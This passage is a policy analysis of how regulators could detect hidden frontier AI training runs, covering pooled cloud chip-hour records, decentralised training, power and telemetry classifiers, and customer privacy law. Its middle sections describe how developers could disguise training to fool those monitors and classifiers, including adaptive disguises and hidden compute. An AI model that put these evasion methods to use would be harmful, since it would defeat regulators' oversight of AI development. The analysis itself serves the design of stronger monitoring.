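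Seferis and Fist would set the limit on the rate so low that a developer who stayed below it would need three or four years for a frontier run. For a run of 10^26 operations over three years, the limit would be about 10^18 operations per second, which about 2,600 of the chips in the example can reach at 40% utilisation. Any of the three providers would therefore flag the customer with 40,000 chips without seeing the others' records. The provider would also flag a company that used 2,600 chips to run a chatbot.

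Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed runs, and assume false alarms do little harm because few companies can afford frontier training. But 2,600 chips is only about half the 5,000-chip cut-off for routine reports, and far more companies can afford 2,600 chips than a frontier run. The procedure would work better for choosing whom to question than as grounds for suspicion.

#### Why they expect it to work, and when it would fail

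Seferis and Fist have an argument about each category. A customer that masks its training can add fake activity but can't remove the computing the training needs. Dividing a run into stages doesn't change the rate. Clusters that train copies of a model at the same time have to exchange updates, and in conventional training each update is about as large as the model itself. Seferis and Fist expect this traffic to be noticeable even if a developer cut it a thousandfold, because a training job normally has little reason to send data outside its cluster and the exchanges would come at regular intervals.

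Seferis and Fist say the procedure fails if clusters can train parts of a model while exchanging almost no data. They knew of no case of this at frontier scale, though researchers have trained some components of small models separately and joined them at the end. Detection would be harder still if each part could be small. They suggest that governments follow the research closely, and they think hardware attestation, in which chips produce signed records of what they have run, might become necessary.

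Even without such a breakthrough, regulators would have to revise the limits regularly. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year, so a model might need a third as much compute next year as it does today. They also accept that the procedure can't detect someone removing the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, because that takes very little compute.

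### Training across distant sites

The low-communication experiments that Seferis and Fist cite used four servers with eight accelerators each, and models of no more than a billion parameters. Researchers have since gone much further. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their machines without a central coordinator. People often confuse the two.

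Distributed training is already normal for the largest developers. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, though the distances between them are not public. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 chips split evenly between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, and kept over 96% of the speed it had achieved at a single site.

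Electricity is a large part of the reason developers might divide a training run between sites. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that connect regions. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart could share a 10-gigawatt run, but Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

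Most decentralised projects cannot count on fast private links, so they rely on methods that need less communication. In one of these, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then combine their changes and continue from the merged model. Later versions also compress the changes or send them a piece at a time. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a related method for models above 100 billion parameters.

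| Training run | Parameters | Machines | Cost of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's two-site test | 340 billion | About 3,000 chips | Under 4% of speed |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 contributors, usually with eight B200s each | About 5.5% of time |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | About 18% of time |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Up to 9 billion | Eight groups of Google chips | Test scores about equal |

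The speed figures leave out any loss of quality. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that result to 10,000 sites suggests a factor of six. Douillard and colleagues found no clear loss with eight groups, although a 1.5-fold difference in compute might barely show in test scores. Covenant-72B, trained on about half as much data as Meta's Llama 2 70B, did slightly better on one general knowledge test (67.1% against 65.6%) and worse on several others. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B is a long way from the frontier.

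The gap with the frontier is even larger in compute. By the usual approximation, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the largest known run. Epoch AI calculates that the compute used in decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. It calculates that decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

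Decentralised runs are much closer to fixed thresholds than to the frontier. Starting from Covenant-72B, growth of 20-fold a year would take them past 10^25 FLOP in the spring of 2027 and past 10^26 around the end of that year. Getting enough chips may be harder than working out the methods. Epoch AI estimates that a network with the computing power of Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could reach about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If decentralised developers could gather hardware worth as much as the Bitcoin network's, about $30 billion, they could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks these developers are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade, but expects their projects to limit the reach of any regulation based on large data centres.

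A frontier run therefore no longer needs a single cluster, but it still needs a few very large ones. If they all belong to one provider, that provider can see the whole run, and Heim and colleagues consider detection relatively straightforward. A rule that treats linked sites as one cluster covers this case. The difficult case for a regulator is a run divided among large clusters at separate providers. No published decentralised run comes near frontier scale, but these runs make such a division more plausible than it was in 2024.

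They also weaken some of the arguments for detection by network traffic. The contributors to Covenant-72B exchanged updates only once every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold. Together, these cut traffic by a factor of over 4,000, well beyond the thousandfold cut that Seferis and Fist thought would still be noticeable. Regular bursts of traffic are also an unreliable sign. Covenant-72B alternated between 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, but in Decoupled DiLoCo the groups exchange a small piece of the model at every step. Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably disguise such patterns. Heavy traffic between data centres is also no longer suspicious in itself, now that the largest developers train across several sites.

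None of these methods reduces the number of operations needed to train a model, and spreading the work over many sites tends to increase it. A customer can disguise its network traffic much more easily than the number of chips it has paid for. Chip-hours are therefore stronger evidence than network traffic, as long as someone adds them up across all parts of the run.

### Who should add up the records

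Heim and colleagues gave one reason pooling might rarely be necessary if the threshold is just above today's models. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would have to divide the next training run among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold, and few providers are big enough. This was a good argument in 2024, but the largest known run is now about five times the 10^26 threshold, and the customer in the example needed only three providers. The argument would apply again only if the regulator kept raising the threshold along with the frontier.

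The providers could exchange records among themselves, so the government would not have to hold a database of every large customer. Seferis and Fist think providers might do this before any law required it. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be telling one another how much compute their customers were buying, and some of those customers compete with them. Heim and colleagues warn that this could raise antitrust problems. Congress could permit the exchange by law, as it did for American banks sharing information about suspected money laundering. Even then, the exchange would work only if every provider with a large cluster took part, and a small provider might see little reason to join.

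With a central register, each provider would send its records to the regulator, which would add them up. Providers would learn nothing about one another's customers, and the regulator would apply the same assumptions about utilisation and number format to all the records. But the register would contain the computing plans of every frontier developer, which would make it a target for spies and for officials who want the information for other purposes.

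Seferis and Fist suggest using customer identifiers instead of legal names, which would work with either arrangement. An independent office could check each customer's identity once and issue a number, and providers would file their records under that number. The regulator would ask for the name only when a customer's total passed the limit. This would hide the identities of smaller customers better than those of large ones. Only about ten firms train models above 10^26 FLOP, and anyone who follows the industry could probably guess which of them a record of 100,000 chips rented in Indiana referred to.

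The office that issues the numbers would have to give the same number to all companies with the same ultimate owner. Otherwise, a developer could divide a training run among its subsidiaries, and the records would never be linked.

A central register that uses customer numbers looks like the best of these designs, mainly because it keeps the information away from competitors. Each record could contain only the customer's number, the site, the type and quantity of chips, and the dates. The regulator needs the site to avoid double-counting, because providers rent from one another and two of them may file a record for the same chips.

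A quarterly report could arrive after the run in the example had ended, because the whole run takes 30 days. Providers should instead report when the customer signs the contract, which already specifies the chips and the dates, and correct the record later if the customer uses less. The regulator would add up each customer's chip-hours over at least nine months, the longest that a training run is likely to be worthwhile, or over 18 months to match the limit that Seferis and Fist assume.

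A register will have gaps, most obviously where a provider abroad doesn't file. If one of the three providers in the example were missing, the other two records would still add up to 57.6 million chip-hours, just over the 56 million at which the regulator would start asking questions. If two were missing, the remaining record would show only about half that threshold.

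## Telling a training run from other work

Records of chip-hours show whether a customer could have trained a large model, but not whether it did. A developer hiding a training run will probably claim that its chips were answering chatbot queries. To check this claim, a provider or regulator can use workload classification, which means judging whether a job is training, inference or something else without reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that this was probably possible for large jobs. Four studies from 2026 test the idea, but none observed a data centre with thousands of chips.

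### Why training leaves a physical trace

Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of data through the model. In the backward pass, they work out how each weight should change to reduce the model's error. They then combine these calculations over the network, update the weights and start the next batch. Inference needs only the forward pass.

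The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given text takes about three times as much computation as running the model over it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats the energy used for this extra computation as a physical limit on concealment. A developer can shift the energy use or train less, but can't update the weights without the extra work. But the ratio is hard to use on its own because an observer doesn't know how much text the chips have processed. An inference job with three times as much text would use about as much energy.

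A large run's power draw also rises and falls regularly, because thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait for one another. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on data-centre power, describes large clusters that may shed 80 to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second, every few seconds. An ordinary cloud data centre runs millions of small, unrelated jobs, so its total power changes over minutes or hours. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports that while eight nodes trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, their power draw followed a square wave, with regular drops on all of them at once. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing at about 67 megawatts for 100,000 H100s.

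Engineers study these swings because they can destabilise the electricity grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) includes power readings from a large production job and notes that several utilities have documented the effect.

Inference has no such synchronized pattern. Serving software adds and removes users' requests at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Processing a prompt also draws more power than generating the answer.

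The weight update leaves a smaller mark, a brief dip in power draw, because the chip is mostly moving numbers in and out of memory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip distinguished training more clearly than anything else in their recordings.

All these signs are patterns over time, and a snapshot is much less useful. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and compared how much calculation each did per byte of data moved. About 35% fell within the range for training.

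### Results without disguise

The experiments differ mainly in how close to the chip they measure. Rahman and Tajdari measured inside it, recording once a second nine readings that Nvidia's standard software already provides, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and physics simulations. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to decide whether each 30-second stretch was training.

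The classifier was right 98.2% of the time over the whole collection, including disguised runs. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. It made no mistakes on new, undisguised runs when its examples covered all nine GPU models, and it was at least 99.4% accurate on a GPU model missing from its examples. New types of job were harder, with accuracy averaging 97.6% when Rahman and Tajdari left out one type at a time and tested the classifier on it.

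Gargiulo and Kulp measured current just outside the chip, with a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. The probe took 10 million readings a second, in five-second recordings. Their 930 ordinary recordings cover 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models it had not been trained on. A slower probe may be enough, since accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second.

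This test is limited because, during inference, the models only read text and never generated any, so the recordings leave out most of what a chatbot does. Every training recording also contained at least one complete weight update. In a large run, each training cycle can take up to ten seconds, so a five-second recording could miss the update entirely.

The third measurement point is the power supply to a whole site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham had no recordings from a real site, so they simulated one in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). A single large job, either training or inference, took 90% of the power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector checked five minutes of readings from one meter for a regular rise and fall in power.

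The beat of a real run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested. A simple test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of the simulated runs when the beat was steady, but only 59% when it wandered slightly. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. This method detected at least 96% of runs however much the beat wandered, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, so it is far less demanding than the probe.

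The facility result is the most relevant to frontier training but has the weakest evidence behind it. The training half of the simulation uses published measurements of real chips and data centres. The false-alarm rate, however, depends on the inference half, which Kimpson and colleagues built themselves and haven't checked against real recordings.

### Results with disguise

A developer hiding a training run from the regulator can also try to disguise it as other work. Rahman and Tajdari tested this in five rounds, inventing new disguises and then retraining a classifier on them, and produced 20 families of disguise. A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs did badly against many of these families and missed one completely. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had been given examples of.

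A regulator can't count on having examples of a disguise, so the better test is how well the classifier detects disguises it has never seen. It detected these about 92% of the time on average. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised jobs that ran on several chips, which is encouraging because frontier training always does. The lowest detection rate for an ordinary disguise was 59%. Two other families of disguises were designed by someone who could inspect the classifier. It detected one 43% of the time, the worst result overall, and the other 87% of the time.

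Rahman and Tajdari compare that case to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator, and call it a disaster scenario. It may be more ordinary than that, because they have released their own classifier for other researchers to attack, and a rule that made every provider run the same software would give many people copies. A regulator should assume that a determined developer will get a copy and change the classifier often.

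Gargiulo and Kulp added 680 recordings of four disguises. For each of three disguises, their classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings without having been trained on that disguise. It caught 48 to 88% of the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power during a weight update raised this to at least 98%, but they designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the method would detect a new one. The rule also caused some extra false alarms on recordings they hadn't used to set it.

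These four disguises cut the developer's training speed by 28 to 69%. To finish the same run, the developer would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours, all of which would appear on its bill. A disguise that works against the classifier can therefore make the developer exceed a limit on chip-hours.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of concealment against their simulated meter, and seven hid very little. The strongest form of the eighth hid the run in 73% of five-minute periods. However, a frontier run lasts for weeks, so a verifier can add up weak evidence. They compared each period's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated periods in which the main job was inference. If *p* is the share of those periods with a score at least as high, then

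factor = 1 / (2√*p*)

and the verifier multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A period that beats all 5,000 has a factor of about 35, so two such periods are enough, and an obvious run could set off the alarm in ten minutes. A typical innocent period, with *p* near 0.5, has a factor of about 0.7, which pulls the product back down.

The verifier caught 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour with this method, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Only three of 2,000 innocent sites set off an alarm in a day. Most of the remaining 13% of hidden runs would have escaped this test no matter how long it continued.

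The concealment left the chips' speed unchanged but made training less efficient, so the developer needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. Another version required 267% more, and the verifier caught all of its runs within six hours. Kimpson and colleagues measured these increases on a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and tuning the training settings reduced the 93% to 81%. The increase could be quite different for a frontier developer.

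### Who must be trusted, and what must be installed

The chip readings are the easiest evidence to collect, because the counters already exist and reading them doesn't slow the job. But whoever controls the computer can falsify them. When a customer rents machines and the provider keeps control of the underlying system, the provider can take the readings, and the regulator needs to trust only the provider and the chip maker. This protection is missing when the customer runs the monitoring software, as it does with NVIDIA's opt-in service, or when a developer owns its data centre.

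Rahman and Tajdari list what the regulator would need in those cases: a way of reading the counters that the operator can't alter, a signature on every reading, and protection against someone replacing the classifier. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that even advanced chips such as the H100 have no sealed log of their own use, and that anyone who controls the host computer can reset or forge the counters. Chip makers would have to add these protections, and the millions of chips already in use may never have them.

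Monfared and colleagues looked for a method that works when neither the computer nor the chip can be trusted. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which comes late if the chip is busy with something else. In one version, the verifier first fills 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory with random data, then later asks for a calculation that uses scattered parts of that data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer arrives more than a third of a second late.

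The puzzles worked as intended alongside language model inference on two types of chip. But a late answer shows only that the chip is busy. Monfared and colleagues didn't test training jobs, and they say they haven't measured the rates of false alarms and missed detections. The overhead is also high, because three of the four puzzles increase power use and slow the customer's work, and the memory test ties up three quarters of an H100's memory. The method would be better for enforcing a rule that certain chips must stay idle than for detecting training.

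An independent power meter avoids forged readings because the regulator owns it. A probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's has to go on each monitored chip, and they expect the regulator would probably need to be on site continuously. Monitoring a sample of chips might be enough. If half the chips in a cluster were training, ten probes placed at random would miss all of them about once in a thousand times, as long as the operator couldn't choose what ran on the chips with probes.

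A facility meter is much easier to install, since it clamps onto an input cable, but its position matters because operators are adding equipment to smooth out power swings for the grid. NVIDIA builds energy storage into the power supplies of its GB300 racks, which can cut peak demand on the grid by up to 30%. A meter outside the rack would detect a weaker beat or none. Kimpson and colleagues would put a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, but with the GB300 that means installing one inside every rack.

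Some operators smooth power with software instead, by making the chips do extra work when the training job pauses. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that this completely removed the training pulses on its cluster. Moving the meter wouldn't help, because the chips themselves draw steady power. Nobody has tested whether a fast probe on the chip could still find the weight updates. A regulator that relies on facility meters should at least require operators to declare any smoothing. Operators who installed it to protect the grid have no reason to hide it.

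| Method | Who must be trusted | What must be installed |
|---|---|---|
| Routine chip readings | Chip maker, and the provider or whoever controls the computer | Software; new hardware protections where the developer owns the machines |
| Probe on the chip's power cable | The regulator's own staff | A sealed probe on every monitored chip, and inspectors on site |
| Facility power meter | The regulator's own staff; the operator, about smoothing | One or more sealed meters at each site, possibly inside racks |
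| Timed puzzles | Almost nobody | Software, and memory set aside on each chip |

For rented compute, the regulator can begin with chip readings, since it already relies on the provider's billing records. Meters are most useful at sites that developers own, where there is no independent provider.

### Four training runs among 2,000 jobs

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose customers have declared 2,000 large jobs as inference, and four of them are really training. With Rahman and Tajdari's overall error rates, the classifier would produce

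- 4 × 98.9% = about 4 true alarms
- 1,996 × 3.06% = about 61 false alarms

and only 6% of the alarms would be correct. In the study itself, 97% of the alarms were correct, but about 62% of the runs there were training.

These figures assume one decision for each job, but the published error rates apply to 30-second stretches. A day contains 2,880 of them, so an innocent job would set off the classifier about 88 times a day. A provider that reported a job after a single alarm would report nearly every job. If it reported only jobs that the classifier flagged most of the time, it could have far fewer than 61 false alarms, as long as the errors are scattered at random. If the errors come from a few unusual types of inference, the same innocent jobs will set off the alarm every day.

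The simplest improvement is to look only at large jobs. If 200 of the 2,000 jobs use at least 5,000 H100 equivalents (the cut-off that fits a threshold of 10^26 FLOP), and these include all four training runs, the number of false alarms falls to six. The filter would miss a training run that a developer had split into smaller jobs, unless someone had first added the parts together.

A power meter is much better at showing that training is under way than at showing how much, so the size of a job has to come from the contract. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that an operator could add a lot of undeclared work to a declared job without using a suspicious amount of energy, because the energy for each operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed. In tests on Nvidia A100s, they hid extra work equal to 41% of the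 machine's capacity. They calculated an upper limit of 116%, which can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. They could lower the limit to about 6%, but only if the verifier could also re-run the declared work, observe the chip's clock speed and make assumptions about the hidden job. No available method lets an outsider check the clock speed.

A second test can also remove false alarms. If the regulator investigates only jobs flagged by both the classifier and a test with the facility meter's error rates (96% detection and 1% false alarms), it is left with 3.8 true alarms and fewer than one false alarm, provided the two tests' errors are independent.

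| Screening method | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 4.0 | 61 | 6% |
| Classifier on the 200 largest jobs | 4.0 | 6 | 40% |
| Classifier and an unrelated second test | 3.8 | 0.6 | 86% |
| Classifier and a second test that repeats half its false alarms | 3.8 | 31 | 11% |

The last row may be closer to the truth for a power meter. Both tests look for patterns in power draw, so an inference job with a regular pattern could fail both. Kimpson and colleagues gave three versions of a power-based classifier five loads that only resembled training, including inference with requests arriving in a steady rhythm. Each version flagged at least 97% of the recordings of every load. A facility meter also measures a whole site or row of racks rather than a single job, so it can't easily test one customer among many.

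A better second test would use a different kind of evidence, the data that leaves a cluster, which providers already meter. A chatbot has to send its answers to users outside the data centre, and this traffic should rise and fall with the time of day. If a job declared as a chatbot sent out almost nothing, it would be worth asking why, although the company might be using the model to process its own documents. No one has measured the error rates of such a test.

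Disguising training runs can reduce the classifier's detection rate to as low as 43%. At that rate, it would catch fewer than two of the four training runs and still raise 61 false alarms. Requiring both tests to raise an alarm would miss some of those runs too. Acting on an alarm from either test would miss fewer runs but produce about 80 false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability rather than a yes or no, so a regulator can choose how many false alarms to accept.

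Sixty-odd alarms are manageable if each leads only to a request for an explanation, but would be intolerable if each led to a suspension. On present evidence, a classifier can help a regulator decide which customers to question, but an alarm doesn't justify a penalty.

### What nobody has tested

The largest training job in these experiments ran on eight chips in one computer, while a frontier run may use 100,000. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to be at least as distinctive because they need so much communication between chips, but this is plausible rather than tested. Every experiment on real hardware, including theirs, used only Nvidia chips, so the results don't cover Google's TPUs or the Trainium chips at New Carlisle, one of the largest AI sites in the world.

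The facility detector may also miss training runs with slower cycles. It searches for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but real training swings repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. Kimpson and colleagues say a verifier could search for slower cycles by analysing longer stretches of data.

Cloud providers could settle many of these questions quickly, since they have the power records and usually know which of their own companies' jobs are training. Before relying on any classifier, a regulator could ask the largest providers to run it for several months on jobs of a known type and report the error rates. The false-alarm rate for ordinary customers matters most, because the published figures come from a small selection of innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari say they didn't test jobs that serve many users at once, which is probably what most large inference clusters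 do.

Mixed use is a related gap. A developer may train and serve models in the same cluster, and it may have permission to fine-tune. A facility meter would also detect the fine-tuning, but couldn't show whether the job exceeded a compute threshold. In the simulation, the detector still found the main training run when that run's share of the computing load fell to a fifth, but the rest was other training and fine-tuning rather than inference.

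Reinforcement learning is the most serious gap because it combines inference, in which the model attempts tasks, with training, in which its weights are updated. None of the four studies tested it. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed 60 steps of reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating the attempts took 49% of the time, or 58% when the model reasoned for longer. *BatchGen* (2026) reports a share of 60 to 80%. A classifier that judged 30 seconds at a time could therefore correctly label half or more of such a run as inference.

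How the chips are arranged also affects what a monitor would see. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese model, describes using the same chips alternately for generating and training, so each chip would show signs of training part of the time. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which presents software for reinforcement learning, describes a separate group of chips for each task. The generating group pauses only to receive new weights, and a monitor on those chips would see inference. The training group might be small enough to fall below a size filter.

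*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation as the two converge. For reinforcement learning, a regulator could keep the distinction by counting a whole cluster as training if some of its chips update a model's weights and others generate the attempts it learns from. This would match the EU's counting rules, which include the compute used to generate private synthetic data in the model's total. The regular delivery of new weights to the generating chips may be the best sign that the chips are linked in this way, but no published study has tried to detect it from outside.

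## Limiting what is collected about customers

Every measurement that helps a regulator find a training run also reveals something about the customer's business. A regime that collects too much could expose personal data and trade secrets, and would give customers a good reason to rent computers elsewhere. The aim is to collect very little beyond what the regulator needs to find large runs.

### What the records give away

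Personal data is the smallest part of the problem, because a regime with a high cut-off covers companies rather than members of the public. But ownership files name directors and shareholders, and login records show where and when individual employees work. The most sensitive personal data, such as people's conversations with a chatbot, is in the customer's code and data, which routine reports do not include.

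Some customers, such as companies that train models for banks or hospitals, also keep their clients' confidential documents on the rented machines. Even the record of a rental can be sensitive. For example, a drug company's competitors would like to know that it had just rented 6,000 chips for three months.

Developers worry most about trade secrets, and billing records alone reveal a good deal about their plans. Suppose a register holds three contracts for one developer:

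- 100,000 chips in Indiana for 90 days from 1 March
- 20,000 chips at the same site from June to August
- 50,000 chips in Europe and Asia from September

With the chips and the 40% utilisation of the earlier examples, the first contract allows about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that about 20 training tokens per parameter made the best use of a given amount of compute. A rival could put that ratio into the usual approximation, with N for the number of parameters:

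3.1 × 10^26 = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

This gives a model of about 1.6 trillion parameters trained on 32 trillion tokens. Developers no longer follow the ratio closely, so the rival would treat these numbers as rough guesses. The dates are more reliable. The smaller summer contract looks like it is for reinforcement learning and testing, and the overseas capacity suggests a launch in September. At $2 per chip-hour, the first contract costs $432 million, which would interest investors as well as competitors.

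Finer measurements reveal more about customers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chips have a confidential mode that switches off detailed profiling and timing because these could leak protected data. So Nvidia treats some of the readings that would be most useful to a regulator as a security risk.

A central register would put all of this information in one place, where it could be leaked or stolen. In 2020, journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 leaked reports that banks had filed with the US Treasury's FinCEN. The Russian-linked intrusion that year, which prompted the Commerce Department's customer-identification proposal, reached one of the department's own bureaus. The proposal would have collected details of foreign developers' security, which would be very useful to a thief. A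 regulator doesn't need to keep those details in the same database as the chip contracts.

Governments might misuse the records. Heim and colleagues think competition between the US and China gives states strong incentives to do so. They cite China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires citizens and companies to assist the intelligence services when directed, and American surveillance orders in 2022 that covered at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

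### What the law allows

The court rulings concern phones, banks and hotels rather than AI training, so some of the legal argument here relies on analogy instead of settled law.

The main US statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, as most cloud providers do. They may not give customer records to a government body unless the customer consents, the government uses legal process, or another exception applies, such as an emergency. A subpoena is enough to obtain a customer's name, address, means of payment, and the times and types of service used. More detailed records generally require a court order based on specific facts, and stored content in practice requires a warrant.

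These rules were written for investigations of particular customers, so they fit routine reporting badly. A provider that volunteered a quarterly list of its large customers would probably break the Act. Congress could solve this by requiring the report in a new statute. A state can't override the federal Act, so it would probably have to make providers obtain each customer's consent in the contract. A developer could then argue that consent it can't refuse isn't valid. The Act also may not cover a campus that Amazon runs for one developer, since that is arguably not a service to the public.

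The Constitution gives customers less protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no Fourth Amendment right in the bank's records of his account. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history, even though a phone company held the records, but it called the decision narrow. A developer could argue that second-by-second telemetry is more like a location history than a bank statement. That argument would probably fail for billing records, because *Carpenter* was based on the privacy of a person's movements. The provider has its own right to contest a demand for records, as the Court confirmed in its 2015 ruling on hotel registers.

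Trade-secret law allows a government to collect secrets but limits what officials can do with them. A federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, exempts confidential business information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it had promised to keep confidential. A monitoring law should therefore promise confidentiality. Lawyers could still dispute whether the number of chips a customer rents is a trade secret, since the provider and perhaps the landlord know it too.

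The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individuals and, as Heim and colleagues note, typically puts fewer limits on data about companies. It covers the names of a French company's directors and its employees' logins, but mostly not the number of chips the company rents. A company needs a legal basis to handle personal data. A legal duty can serve as that basis only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so an American reporting duty isn't enough by itself. A foreign authority's demand for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, though the company may have other lawful grounds for the transfer.

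The European Court of Justice has struck down two arrangements for transferring personal data to the US, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because they failed to protect Europeans' privacy rights. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to their replacement in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires US providers to hand over data they control even when it is stored abroad. A provider can therefore face an American order that European law forbids it to obey. Leaving personal names out of routine reports avoids most of this conflict.

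### Graduated access

Under a graduated scheme, the regulator needs a stronger reason to obtain each level of more revealing information. The figures in this version are derived from the cut-offs and time limits already proposed for the central register.

| Information | What the provider keeps | What the regulator can obtain | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and billing records | Everything it needs for billing | Above 5,000 H100 equivalents: customer number, site, chips and dates. The name, once the customer's chip-hours pass the limit for questions | Provider: seven years. Regulator: 18 months after the contract ends, or longer for an open case |
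| Cluster measurements | Summaries of power and network traffic for large clusters | Summaries for one customer, on a specific suspicion | 12 months |
| Chip-level telemetry | Readings it already collects on large clusters | The result of a test that the provider runs, on a specific suspicion; raw readings if the customer disputes the result | 12 months |
| Code and data | Nothing extra | Only what a court orders or the customer agrees to show | Until the case closes |

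A specific suspicion should mean a fact about one customer, beyond its nationality, that the regulator writes down before it asks providers for more information. For example, one customer rented 40,000 chips from each of three providers, for a total of 86 million chip-hours. That exceeds the 56 million at which the regulator starts asking questions, so the regulator learns the customer's name. If the customer has given no notice of a training run and claims the chips were serving a chatbot, the regulator can ask each provider to run a classifier on its stored readings and send back only the result.

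The retention periods depend on how long a hidden run could last. Providers should keep telemetry for 12 months because a worthwhile training run can take nine months, and an investigator may need readings from its first day. The readings should then be deleted so that they can't be stolen. Data centres could easily store them for longer, since nine readings a second from 5,000 chips, at four bytes each, come to only about 16 gigabytes a day. The regulator would keep its copy for 18 months, the longest period over which it might add up the parts of a divided run. Providers would keep billing records for longer, as California's SB 1047 would have required.

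The law should also limit what the government can use the records for. Governments buy AI services and negotiate trade deals, and a register of developers' plans would help them do both. A simple rule would let officials use the register to enforce the compute rules but require a court order for any other use, including criminal investigations.

To enforce that limit, the register should record who looked up which customer and why, in a log that its users can't edit. An inspector from outside the agency would review the log and publish the number of searches each year. Logs deter idle browsing but do less to stop an authorised insider, such as the one who leaked the FinCEN reports. The system should therefore also prevent any official from downloading more than a few customers' records at a time.

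Notifying customers has a precedent in banking. Two years after *Miller*, Congress passed a law that generally requires federal agencies to notify individuals before obtaining their bank records, though it doesn't protect corporations. Under a compute regime, customers would receive a copy of each routine report. They would also receive advance notice of any request for telemetry, unless a judge agreed that advance notice would let them destroy evidence. The judge would have to decide within days, because a large run can finish in a month. Even if the judge allowed the delay, the customer would learn of the request within 90 days.

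### Sharing less than the full record

Pseudonymous customer numbers are the simplest technical protection. The office that issues them could run each company's registration number through a one-way function, which produces a code that nobody can work backwards. The office must also mix in a secret key, so that only it can connect a code with a company. Without the key, anyone could put the registration numbers of all the well-known AI companies through the same function and see which codes matched.

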